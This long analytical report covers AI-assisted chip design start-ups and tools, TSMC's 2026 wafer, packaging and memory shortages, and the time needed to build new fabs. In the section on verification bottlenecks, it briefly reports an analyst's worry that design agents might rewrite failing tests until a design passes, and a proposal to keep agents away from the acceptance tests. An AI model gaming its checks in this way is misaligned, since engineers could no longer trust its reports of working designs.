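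Many chip companies, including Nvidia, are already "fabless": they design chips but own no factories. Sequoia Capital's *Ricursive Intelligence*, a page by one of the company's investors, describes a further step to "designless" companies. A client would choose its trade-offs, such as speed against power, and Ricursive would deliver a design ready for the foundry. Goldie has said that Ricursive's approach cuts the design cycle from years to weeks. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that in October 2026 she talked about what companies could do if designing a chip took one week.

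Ricursive's main technical idea is to optimize the whole chip at once. Engineers normally divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimize each separately, which rules out layouts that span several blocks. The founders cited as an example a ring-shaped arrangement from AlphaChip that surprised engineers and then performed better. They also mentioned wavy layouts from the new system but said they would share details later.

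How much time this could save depends on how many design stages Ricursive can automate, and accounts differ on that. etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* says Ricursive's work starts after the architecture, RTL and verification are finished. LeBigData's *Ricursive lève 335 M$ et atteint 4 milliards de valorisation* describes a platform that covers the process from design to final verification. If etn.se is right, Ricursive can't cut the whole design process to weeks. In Wang's hypothetical 100-week project, integration and physical layout take 20 weeks, so even completing both instantly would leave 80 weeks of work.

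Ricursive doesn't appear to have shown a finished chip or named a customer. Its most concrete product so far is an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that the company developed and trained the model for $32 million, and that the model beats much larger American open-weight models on a test of agentic coding. Training a strong model so cheaply is impressive, but it is little evidence that the company can design a good chip. Ricursive also designed the model to run well on Nvidia hardware, so its own loop between chips and AI hasn't started.

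Ricursive has released only a general-purpose version of the model and kept the chip-design version to itself. It could still sell the chip-design version's output to everyone, and LeBigData names AMD and Intel as the kind of customers it wants. But Goldie sees design services as a first phase. "Why not build our own chips? Why not train our own models?" she asked, according to Hawley. If the technology worked as well as she hopes, competing with its customers might be more profitable for Ricursive than serving them.

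Other start-ups have come a bit closer to a working product, but have not produced finished chips. Architect Labs raised $24 million to compete with Broadcom and Marvell in custom chips (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). Its system took an AI chip called Redwood from specification to prototype in under two weeks, with no engineers involved in design, verification or programming, according to Darth Sahara (2026, *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*). The prototype ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This is a useful test of the logic, but it does not test the custom layout or manufacturing.

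In November, a start-up claimed that AI agents had designed Frostbite, a processor with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that this figure comes from tests before manufacturing, and that the advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI hadn't tuned.

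Cheaper design could still bring in new competitors, even if these companies deliver much less than they promise. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600 million to $650 million, 50 to 70% of it labour. If AI halved the labour cost, a design would cost roughly $150 million to $230 million less. OpenAI and Google can already afford to design chips, so the saving would matter more to companies that can't.

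### How much faster a whole project gets

Synopsys' 50-fold speed-up is for one task, and its baseline is vague. In a footnote, Synopsys says only that it compared against traditional verification without its agent technology. It doesn't name the chip, give its size or say how many engineers worked on the traditional verification. Wang warns against comparing or multiplying the vendors' figures, because each vendor chose its own task, baseline and standard for a finished result.

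Cadence's claims for AuraStack show that large speedups on individual tasks can bring a much smaller speedup in time to market. The company says simulation is up to 20 times faster and design work up to 15 times faster, but products reach the market at most twice as fast.

The next table applies some of Synopsys' figures to Wang's 100-week project, in which specification and RTL take 15 weeks and verification takes 35. It assumes that debugging takes half of the verification time and that doubling productivity halves the time a task takes.

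| Claim | Where it applies | Weeks left | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging 25–40% shorter | Half of verification | 93–96 | 1.05–1.08 times as fast |
| Productivity doubled | RTL and verification | 75 | 1.3 times |
| Productivity five times as high | RTL and verification | 60 | 1.7 times |
| 50 times faster | All verification | 66 | 1.5 times |

Speeding up both RTL and verification fivefold would save more time than speeding up verification alone 50-fold. The table is also generous to Synopsys, because the company's March figures were for front-end work that normally takes a team four to six months on a large chip. That is much less than all the RTL and verification in a two- to three-year design project.

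The 20% gain in coverage could be worth more than the speed if it spares projects a second manufacturing run. Synopsys hasn't published how many serious bugs its agent finds.

Surveys show no sign yet that AI tools have made chip projects more reliable. In the 2024 Wilson Research survey, 75% of chip projects ran late and only 14% achieved first-time success. The success rate had fallen further by the 2026 edition, although AI-assisted tools had been on sale for years. Wang cautions that changes in the mix and complexity of projects make such trends hard to interpret, so the tools may have helped with chips that were getting harder to design. The 2026 edition is also too early to show the effect of the agents announced in July 2026, because most of the projects it covers started before those agents existed.

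### When checking becomes the slow step

Once AI can write circuit code quickly, the time it takes to check that code limits how fast a project can move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has ten machines and each design takes one machine six hours to simulate, so the team can check 40 designs a day. If an AI agent raises the number of drafts from 20 a day to 200, the number checked only doubles, from 20 to 40. The other 160 wait in a queue, and engineers still have to review the results of the designs that pass.

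Wang argues that producing too many drafts can reduce the number of changes a team finishes, because poor drafts take up machines, licences and reviewers that better ones need. Even a one-line edit can force engineers to repeat much of the layout and timing work if that line controls a signal used all over the chip.

Using more AI to check designs helps only if the checker doesn't repeat the designer's mistakes. An agent that misunderstands the specification may write a faulty circuit and a test that the faulty circuit passes. Running several models doesn't solve this if they were all trained on similar data or given the same mistaken specification. Wang is most concerned about agents that rewrite a failing test until the design passes. He proposes that the agent suggesting a change should have no control over the tests used to accept or reject it.

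CHIA lets engineers enforce this kind of separation, and Cui and colleagues show that AI-written circuits can pass demanding tests. In one of their workflows, an agent writes a circuit, automatic tests measure its speed and check that it works, and the agent tries again if the circuit falls short. The team had agents improve an open-source processor, then ran a standard set of test programs on it in full, which took more than 25 trillion instructions. The improved processor ran them correctly, was faster than the original, and met its targets for clock speed and area.

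Such thorough testing takes a lot of machine time. At 50 million instructions a second, one FPGA would take almost six days to run 25 trillion instructions. Cui and colleagues designed CHIA to spread work over hundreds of machines because individual steps can take from milliseconds to days.

An AI lab's main hardware advantage, its AI accelerators, is less useful for chip design than it seems. Burke notes that verification mostly runs on ordinary processors, so a lab can't simply move that work to its accelerators. Nvidia reports that its new Vera processor runs two leading verification tools up to 1.5 times as fast, a small gain compared with what AI has done for drafting. Some other steps run well on GPUs. Synopsys says one of its circuit simulators is up to 18 times faster on them, and it sells that simulator to everyone.

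### Keeping the best design model secret

A lab could avoid sharing its gains by keeping its best chip-design model to itself. OpenAI, for example, used specialised internal models on Jalapeño. If such a model were far better than the commercial agents, rivals couldn't catch up by buying those agents.

The lab would still need other companies to finish its chip. OpenAI used standard EDA tools for the final checks on Jalapeño, and a foundry needs reliable results from those checks before manufacturing a chip. A lab also buys ready-made circuit blocks. Its AI could eventually design replacements, but they would still have to be proven in real chips, as the purchased blocks already have been. The foundry's process data is the hardest to replace. TSMC learns how its transistors behave by making and measuring them, and even a smarter model can't derive that data from general knowledge.

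The lab would still have an advantage, because it can buy the same tools, blocks and data as its rivals and then add its private model. Burke says it isn't yet clear whether AI labs will connect their general coding agents directly to the design tools. If they did, the agents that Synopsys and Cadence sell might become less important, although the labs would still need the design tools themselves. Secrecy agreements could also help the leader, since a lab that had trained a model on confidential process data might not be allowed to sell that model to others.

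OpenAI, at least, doesn't seem to want to keep everything to itself. OpenAI's Richard Ho told Tom's Hardware that every chip-design team should be able to work at the new pace, and that there is "a lot of benefit in industry generally that we want to enable". He hinted that OpenAI would soon say more about how it will do this.

A lab's advantage depends on how much better its private model is than the tools rivals can buy. In Wang's example, commercial agents double everyone's productivity in RTL and verification, while one lab's secret model makes that lab five times as productive. Rivals then need 75 weeks for a chip and the lab needs 60. The lab saves 15 weeks on each project, so a rival that started 15 weeks earlier would finish at the same time.

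## TSMC's 2026 shortage: who gets the wafers

A lab that finishes its chip design 15 weeks before a rival still needs a factory to make the chip. In 2026 TSMC's most advanced factories were full, and customers wanted far more wafers than TSMC could produce. How much compute each customer got therefore depended heavily on how TSMC divided its output, however good the customer's designs were.

### Four chip families on one process node

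TSMC began shipping N3 wafers in 2023, and at first most went into phones and PCs. Google's TPUs and AMD's MI350 accelerators were the first big AI chips to use N3. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 followed in 2026, while Google was ordering many more TPUs for itself and for customers such as Anthropic. In its March analysis of the shortage, SemiAnalysis notes that Rubin systems also need other N3 chips, including Nvidia's Vera processor and the switches that connect the GPUs.

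TSMC wasn't ready for the demand from AI data centers. Companies started building them on a huge scale in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. More money couldn't end the shortage quickly, because TSMC had no spare cleanroom space for new machines. SemiAnalysis expected demand to exceed supply for about two more years.

It also forecast that TSMC would use more than 100% of its N3 capacity in the second half of 2026. A fab can exceed its nominal capacity by running its machines harder and sending wafers elsewhere for some steps. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, described similar methods in July in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and said TSMC was also converting machines from its older 5-nanometre lines to N3.

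SemiAnalysis estimated that AI chips, including the processors and network chips around the accelerators, would use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Even if N3 output didn't grow, AI chips would get over 40% more wafers in 2027 than in 2026. The extra wafers would come from phones and PCs, some of which are moving to the newer N2 node.

Phone makers had ordered about 437,000 N3 wafers for 2026. SemiAnalysis calculated what would happen if weak phone sales released some of them:

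| Share of phone wafers released | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

AI designers would also need enough memory and packaging to turn these wafers into working accelerators.

By the autumn, it wasn't clear that phones had lost wafers to AI chips. TSMC's revenue from phone chips rose 10% in the third quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript of TSMC's October earnings call. Revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose 22%. Phone makers usually stock up for new models at that time of year, and some of the growth probably came from N2, so these figures don't show how many N3 wafers moved from phone chips to high-performance computing.

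### How large the gap is

In January, Wei told investors that he had asked cloud companies whether they had enough electricity for all their planned data centers. He said they replied that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (quoted in the newsletter Stratechery). By February, customers had booked all of TSMC's N3 capacity through 2027, according to TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026).

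TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget during the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but the shortage continued. In July, Wei called the gap between demand and supply "very big". Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that he joked at a ceremony in Arizona in December that he had no more wafers to share with customers. Minutes later, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said she couldn't leave without asking him for more.

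Estimates of the gap vary widely. In early 2026, Maruccia reported in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that Wei had said customers wanted three times as many of the most advanced chips as TSMC could make. On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he thought his colleagues all assumed that demand was 30 to 50% above supply, but Wei wouldn't give a number.

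The higher estimate probably includes orders that customers wouldn't need if everyone got what they asked for. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three chip designers each expect to win half of the market, their forecasts add up to 150% of it.

### Packaging and memory

Logic wafers, packaging and HBM can run short independently. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the world supply of each for chips shipped in 2025, and the shares that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used.

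| Input | World supply | Share used by the four AI designers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nanometres | 3.2–3.5 million | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | 580,000–625,000 | Over 90% |
| HBM | About $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

A CoWoS wafer connects chips that a fab has already made, so the two wafer counts aren't comparable. The 12% comes to about 400,000 logic wafers, fewer than phone makers ordered on N3 alone for 2026. AI designers could therefore get more logic wafers by taking them from phones, but they had no similar source of extra packaging or HBM.

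Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis thought packaging was becoming less of a problem and logic wafers were now the main limit. But in July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that the machines that test finished chips were also scarce.

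These two accounts may both be right. SemiAnalysis explains that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its N3 output, because packaging lines are useless without chips to package. If packaging capacity closely matches N3 output, some extra wafers are enough to make packaging the limit again.

Customers can also go elsewhere more easily for packaging than for any other step. TSMC has sent CoWoS work to specialised packaging firms before, and Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's rival method, EMIB, to different degrees. Wei welcomed this in July because more packaging from others lets TSMC sell more wafers. In October he still called CoWoS the customers' first choice, according to United Daily News.

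HBM supply is harder to expand. According to SemiAnalysis, HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the latest type, HBM4, takes nearly four times as much. Newer accelerators also need more HBM. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, so the same supply is enough for only two-thirds as many GPUs.

Prices don't encourage memory makers to switch to HBM either, because ordinary memory became so expensive in 2026 that it earned them about as much as HBM or more. Weak sales of phones and PCs would make some room for HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free ordinary memory equal to almost 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three times the wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, so converting all the freed capacity would add only about a quarter to the HBM supply.

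The value of an AI-designed improvement depends partly on which input runs out first. Suppose a lab has enough logic wafers for 100,000 accelerators, enough packaging for 90,000 and enough HBM for 80,000. It gets 80,000 accelerators, even if its AI makes the processor 20% smaller. If the AI instead reduces the memory each chip needs by 20%, the lab gets 90,000, and packaging becomes the limit.

### How TSMC divides its output

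TSMC doesn't publish a formula for allocating wafers, but its own statements and press reports describe much of the process. Each year, customers first tell TSMC how many wafers they expect to need, and TSMC compares the totals with its own estimate of the market. It also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies that buy accelerators from firms such as Nvidia.

TSMC then checks whether customers can use the chips they ask for. Wei said in July that TSMC was tracking the buildings, locations and server racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to check construction and power at data centers in the United States.

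TSMC is careful because it would be left with expensive, idle factories if the boom ended. Maruccia notes that TSMC had this problem after the pandemic. A market analyst in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) warns that chipmakers would quickly be hurt if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, for example because AI labs were developing new models more slowly.

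A customer's finances seem to matter more than they used to. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) describes a system in which TSMC sets each customer a credit limit based on its balance sheet, past defaults and business outlook. A customer that orders more than its limit has to pay cash for the excess. TechSpot got this from a Chinese technology site that cited unnamed industry sources, but it fits with TSMC's fear of building too much.

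If the system works as described, it favours companies that are already rich. A company with a $10 billion limit that wants $12 billion of wafers needs $2 billion in cash. A start-up with the same chip and a $1 billion limit would need $11 billion for the same order. A young lab can partly avoid this by ordering through a larger company, as OpenAI does with Broadcom, though Broadcom will presumably want some security of its own.

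TSMC also favours large customers with steady orders. Maruccia reports in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only* that much of the N3 capacity goes to Apple and Nvidia, while AMD and Intel get smaller amounts. SemiAnalysis adds that TSMC now puts AI companies ahead of phone makers, because their large chips bring in more money and their long-term commitments make demand easier to predict.

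Wei also said that TSMC works with customers to balance the numbers of accelerators and ordinary processors, because an AI data center needs both and TSMC makes both on the same nodes. If TSMC gave nearly all its wafers to accelerators, some accelerators might have to wait for processors.

Price plays a smaller part in allocating wafers than it would in an auction. Wei said TSMC wouldn't suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive that. TechSpot reports that Taiwanese chip designers expect to pay foundries 10% to more than 20% more in 2027. That increase is much too small to bring demand down to supply, so TSMC has to decide which customers go without.

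Government rules can also delay orders. TSMC reportedly paused some shipments in November while it checked whether chip designers complied with a new US export rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

### Refusals to Nvidia and Broadcom, and later shifts

Maruccia, citing The Information, reports that around the start of 2026 TSMC turned down requests for more production even from Nvidia and Broadcom, two of its biggest customers. Broadcom wanted the extra capacity for Google's TPUs, so the refusal limited Google's supply and probably Anthropic's.

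Nvidia and Google, two of the richest companies in the world, couldn't buy more wafers at short notice. SemiAnalysis explains that because TSMC's N3 capacity is full, one customer can get more only if another gives some up.

A lab whose AI finishes a chip design six months early can't expect TSMC to find wafers six months early too. A company that already has N3 wafers on order can use some of them for a new design and make fewer of its older chips, so faster design helps established customers more than a lab making its first chip.

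TSMC changed its allocation during the year. The Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes reported in September that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more N3 capacity because it had sent TSMC more AI chip designs. The article, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), still describes Nvidia and Apple as the dominant customers for both wafers and packaging.

Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). One reason is that AI agents increase demand for ordinary processors (CPUs), which AMD also makes.

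When total capacity is growing, the leader can lose share and still get more chips, so smaller companies can catch up without taking chips away from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia's share of packaging falls from 60% to 50% while total capacity grows by half. Nvidia would get 25% more packaging than before, and its rivals together would get almost 90% more.

### What TSMC's customers share

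A shared foundry makes competitors more equal in one important way, because they can all use its newest technology. Four rival accelerator designers moved to N3 within about a year of each other. Nvidia, the largest, was among the last because it had kept its Blackwell chips on an older process.

A14, TSMC's next major node after N2, should bring another shared gain. Wei said it would make chips 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or cut power by 25 to 30% at the same speed, and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. TSMC plans volume production for 2028. In October he said more customers were working with A14 than had worked with N2 at the same stage.

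If AI helped TSMC develop A14's successor a year sooner, those customers could all use it a year sooner. A better manufacturing method from one of the labs would also reach all of them, as higher yields do.

Improvements to ASML's machines also reach TSMC's competitors, but slowly. ASML already makes a more precise lithography machine, called High-NA. Wei said in October that TSMC would start using it in 2030, when he expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. If a lab's AI helped ASML build a better machine, the lab and its rivals might wait just as long to benefit.

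TSMC also has good commercial reasons to keep many customers. When an analyst asked in July whether it depended too much on its five largest customers, Wei answered that many new companies were entering the AI business and that some were growing very fast. In December, foreign investors were avoiding TSMC's shares partly because they worried about Nvidia's future orders, and they wanted to know whether other chip designers could replace any orders TSMC lost (The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026)). An exclusive deal with one AI lab would make the risk of relying on so few customers much worse.

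Such a deal would also send everyone else to Samsung and Intel. The shortage has already pushed some demand to them, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026). Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI chips, which TSMC will also make. But Wei knows that customers can't leave quickly. He said it takes about five years to learn a new process, test chips on it and raise production.

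That gives TSMC a lot of power over its customers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites industry sources who said TSMC had become more open about using this power by October. So far, TSMC seems to have used it to raise prices and demand firmer commitments rather than to pick one winner in AI.

TSMC also shows no sign of rewarding good design directly. It looks at forecasts, finances, data centers and past orders, and a lab with a brilliant chip but no customers would do badly on all of these.

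### Same technology, different amounts

TSMC's customers have access to the same technology, but they don't get the same number of wafers. If Nvidia gets ten times as many wafers as a new competitor with an equally good chip, it can supply ten times as much compute. Improvements in TSMC's manufacturing don't change that ratio, because both companies can use them.

Apple and Nvidia get the most wafers, and neither is a leading AI lab. Apple uses most of its share for phones and computers. Nvidia sells its GPUs to nearly all the big labs and cloud companies, so its large share doesn't give any one lab a lead. But many labs depend on Nvidia's decisions as well as TSMC's, because Nvidia has to choose among its customers when GPUs are scarce.

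Google, by contrast, can keep all the extra TPUs if it gets more N3 wafers through Broadcom. OpenAI could do the same with Jalapeño if it ordered the chip in large numbers. As more labs design their own chips, TSMC's decisions about who gets wafers will affect the balance between them more directly.

The number of wafers at stake is large compared with what AI has added to chip design so far. If a company gets 200,000 N3 wafers a year and AI makes its accelerator 10% better, it gains as much compute as 20,000 more wafers would provide. That is slightly less than 5% of the N3 wafers that phone makers ordered for 2026. One disappointing year for phone sales could therefore give a company as much extra compute as a good AI-assisted redesign, provided TSMC offered it the wafers.

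### Buying up a new node: Apple and N3

A rich customer can also gain a temporary monopoly on shared technology by reserving a new node's early output. Apple reportedly took nearly all of TSMC's first N3 wafers in 2023 for its iPhone and Mac processors. Qualcomm and MediaTek, its main competitors in phone processors, released N3 chips about a year later.

Part of Apple's head start may have come from being willing to pay for a process that others didn't want yet. SemiAnalysis says the first version of N3 had poor yields and cost too much for the improvement it offered, and that more customers adopted the node when a cheaper version, N3E, came out.

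An AI lab would find it harder to do the same, because accelerators use much larger dies than phones do, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of working dies is e^(−A×D), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The table uses invented values of D, 0.2 for a young process and 0.05 for a mature one.

| Die | Young process | Mature process |
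|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 82% work | 95% work |
| AI processor, 8 cm² | 20% work | 67% work |

The phone maker loses fairly little by starting early, while the AI lab would throw away four out of five dies. But designers can save many damaged AI chips by switching off the faulty parts, and they can build an accelerator from several smaller dies. AMD is already using N2 for the main computing dies of its MI400. Wei also said phone and AI customers were both interested in A14, so AI companies may compete with Apple for the early wafers.

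A lab that bought all the wafers from a node's first year would gain an advantage about as large as the node's improvement to chips. With A14, that might be 25 to 30% less power for the same work. This useful advantage would last only until TSMC had enough capacity for others, and the lab would have to commit its money years in advance.

### How a better chip can win more wafers

A lab with a better chip design can end up with a larger share of the foundry's wafers, which is the most serious reason to doubt that sharing a foundry keeps AI labs even. A better chip gets more compute out of each wafer. The lab can sell that compute, or the AI that runs on it, and use the money to reserve more wafers.

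Suppose TSMC has 200 wafers a year for two labs and gives each 100 in the first year. Lab A's chip produces 1.5 units of compute per wafer and lab B's produces 1. Each unit earns the same amount, and both labs spend everything they earn on wafers for the next year. If TSMC divides the wafers in proportion to what each lab offers, A can offer $150 for every $100 from B, so A gets 120 wafers in the second year and B gets 80. A's wafers then produce 180 units of compute, against 80 for B.

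The table shows how much compute each lab adds per year, as A : B, under this rule and under one where TSMC always gives each lab 100 wafers.

| How TSMC divides the wafers | B's chip | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | Never improves | 150 : 100 | 150 : 100 | 150 : 100 |
| By money offered | Never improves | 150 : 100 | 180 : 80 | 208 : 62 |
| Equally | Matches A's from year two | 150 : 100 | 150 : 150 | 150 : 150 |
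| By money offered | Matches A's from year two | 150 : 100 | 180 : 120 | 180 : 120 |

If money decides and B never improves its chip, A's advantage in new compute grows from 1.5 times to 3.4 times in two years, although A designed only one better chip. The last row may be more important. B catches up in design after a year, but A keeps adding 1.5 times as much compute as B because it still earns more and still gets 120 wafers.

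The example exaggerates the effect because labs also get money from investors and other businesses. If each lab raised another $100, A would offer $250 to B's $200 and get 111 wafers in the second year instead of 120. A's extra share would then shrink each year once B had an equally good chip. Labs also earn money from the chips they already own, so one year's better chips would change their income less than the example assumes.

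TSMC's long-standing relationships and fairly small price rises keep customers' shares of its wafers closer to the previous year's than they would be if it sold to the highest bidder. Money still helps, because a richer customer can commit to orders further ahead, get a higher credit limit, pay cash for more and finish the data centers that TSMC wants to see before it hands over the chips. The real outcome is probably between the rows for equal shares and the rows for money.

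Better algorithms can start the same process, because they also raise what a lab earns from its chips and can spend on wafers.

The example is harsher on B than a growing industry would be, because it fixes the total at 200 wafers, so A can gain only what B loses. TSMC expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, so B could get more wafers each year even while its share fell. That would let B keep competing but wouldn't by itself close the gap with A.

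## Building a new fab: TSMC Arizona and the Terafab project

A lab that owned a fab wouldn't have to compete for TSMC's wafers, and it could refuse to make chips for its rivals. No leading AI lab owns one, but SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, wants to build a very large fab in Texas with Tesla. Elon Musk runs both companies, and neither has mass-produced advanced chips. TSMC's first advanced fab in Arizona shows roughly how long such a project takes, even for the most experienced manufacturer.

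In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's C.C. Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up (raise output and yield). The total is three to five years if the manufacturing process already exists. In July he said TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up.

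### TSMC's first Arizona fab

TSMC announced the fab in May 2020. It planned to spend about $12 billion, make 20,000 wafers a month and start production in 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces the fab |
| April 2021 | Construction begins |
| December 2022 | The first machines arrive |
| July 2023 | TSMC postpones production to 2025 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Volume production begins |

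TSMC's Arizona building was ready for its first machines after about 20 months. TSMC then needed almost two more years to install the equipment and reach volume production. Mark Liu, its chairman at the time, blamed the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the specialised machines, and TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Production began slightly ahead of the revised schedule, so the shortage probably delayed it by months rather than years.

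The second Arizona fab isn't going any faster. TSMC announced it in December 2022 and expects volume production in the second half of 2027, four and a half to five years later. TSMC had postponed the project once, then sped it up because of strong demand. By April 2026 the building was complete, but production was still more than 14 months away, even though TSMC had been making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan for years.

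TSMC has also started building a third fab and is applying for permits for a fourth, according to its statement on SemiWiki. The third fab will make 2-nanometre chips. TSMC originally planned to make them there by the end of the decade, but SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* reports that the company decided in October 2025 to start sooner.

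TSMC has raised its planned spending in Arizona to $265 billion. The latest $100 billion will pay for "four or more" additional fabs, including packaging plants, or up to $25 billion each. Running fabs is expensive too. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reports that the Arizona business made a profit of NT$41 million in the third quarter of 2025, down 99% from the quarter before. TSMC can cover weak quarters in Arizona with profits from Taiwan, but a lab with only one fab couldn't do that.

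### A faster fab in Taiwan

TSMC builds faster in Taiwan. It broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan in January 2018, began moving in machines about a year later, and started volume production of 5-nanometre chips in the first half of 2020. The whole process took a little over two years, compared with three and a half in Arizona. Starting production was also harder at Fab 18 because its manufacturing process was new, whereas the Arizona fab uses a 4-nanometre process that TSMC had already developed from the 5-nanometre one.

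More than a year of the difference therefore seems to come from the location rather than the technology. Taiwan has many workers who have installed chipmaking machines before. TSMC also starts its newest processes there because the engineers who run the production lines have to work closely with its researchers.

Adding to an existing site can be faster still. TSMC told investors in April 2026 that it was adding an N3 fab to its Tainan complex, with volume production in the first half of 2027. It didn't say when construction had begun, so the building time could be much longer than a year. But the new fab can share staff, suppliers and expertise with the fabs already there, while an AI lab starting on an empty site would have none of these.

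### Waiting for the machines

A fab needs a steady electricity supply, very pure water and a cleanroom, where filters keep dust away from the wafers. Construction companies know how to build all this, but they can't supply ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 to all its customers, and it has been expanding since. If each wafer passes through an EUV machine 20 times and each machine can handle 2,500 passes a day, a fab making 100,000 wafers a month would need roughly 27 machines, or about 60% of ASML's 2024 output. A million wafers a month, Musk's eventual goal, would need about 270 machines, or six years of output at the 2024 rate.

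New customers also have to queue for EUV machines. The semiconductor analyst Stacy Rasgon thinks a first-time buyer would probably wait "a couple of years" (quoted in Jacobs, 2026, *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*). TSMC is in a better position because it plans its orders with suppliers long in advance. In July it said it didn't expect equipment bottlenecks, although in April Wei had said supply was still very tight despite efforts to get machines sooner.

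### Learning to make working chips

Once the machines are in place, engineers run test wafers, look for defects, adjust the process and try again. An advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, so a ramp of one to two years allows only about three to seven complete runs if each run waits for the results of the last. Engineers save some time by starting new batches before the old ones finish and by testing a few steps separately.

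AI could help a lot at this stage by tracing defects to the machine that caused them and choosing more informative experiments. If engineers normally needed six runs to reach a good yield and AI could do it in three, the ramp would take half as long. But AI would have little effect on the length of each run, because the wafer still has to go through every step.

There doesn't seem to be a public measurement of how much AI has shortened the ramp of any new leading-edge fab. TSMC says it is getting more wafers out of its existing fabs through higher productivity, but it hasn't said how much of the gain comes from AI.

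AI could also shorten some of the work before production by designing the building, preparing permit applications and scheduling the installation. The benefit would be small if the fab then had to wait for ASML to deliver its EUV machines. The next table gives an example for a new company that orders these machines on the day construction begins. The first row uses rounded times from TSMC Arizona and adds a two-year wait for the EUV machines. The speed-ups in the other rows are invented.

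| Scenario | Months until building is ready | Months until EUV machines arrive | Installation and ramp | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods | 20 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Robots build four times as fast | 5 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| AI also halves installation and ramp | 5 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| ASML also delivers in six months | 5 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Faster construction alone saves no time in this example, because the finished building stands empty until the EUV machines arrive. A real fab could save some time by installing its other machines first, but it couldn't make advanced chips without EUV.

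### What SpaceX and Tesla have announced

Musk launched Terafab in March 2026 with the goal of making enough chips each year to use a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports that he put the world's current output of AI chips at about 20 gigawatts a year, so his goal is 50 times that. He said his companies would keep buying chips from TSMC, Samsung and Micron in the meantime.

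The project has two sites. Tesla says it broke ground in April on a research fab in Austin, which Musk expects to cost about $3 billion and make perhaps a few thousand wafers a month. SpaceX is responsible for the first phase of the main plant, in rural Grimes County. In August, *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* (Kite, 2026) reported that this phase would cost $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs. Earlier planning documents put the cost at $55 billion for the initial construction and up to $119 billion with all the expansions, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026).

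| Part of the project | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research fab in Austin | Under construction |
| First test chip from Austin | Planned for May or June 2027 |
| Main plant in Grimes County | At most in early construction |
| Volume production | Planned for the third quarter of 2028 |
| Manufacturing process | Intel's 14A, planned |
| Role for TSMC | In discussion as of October |

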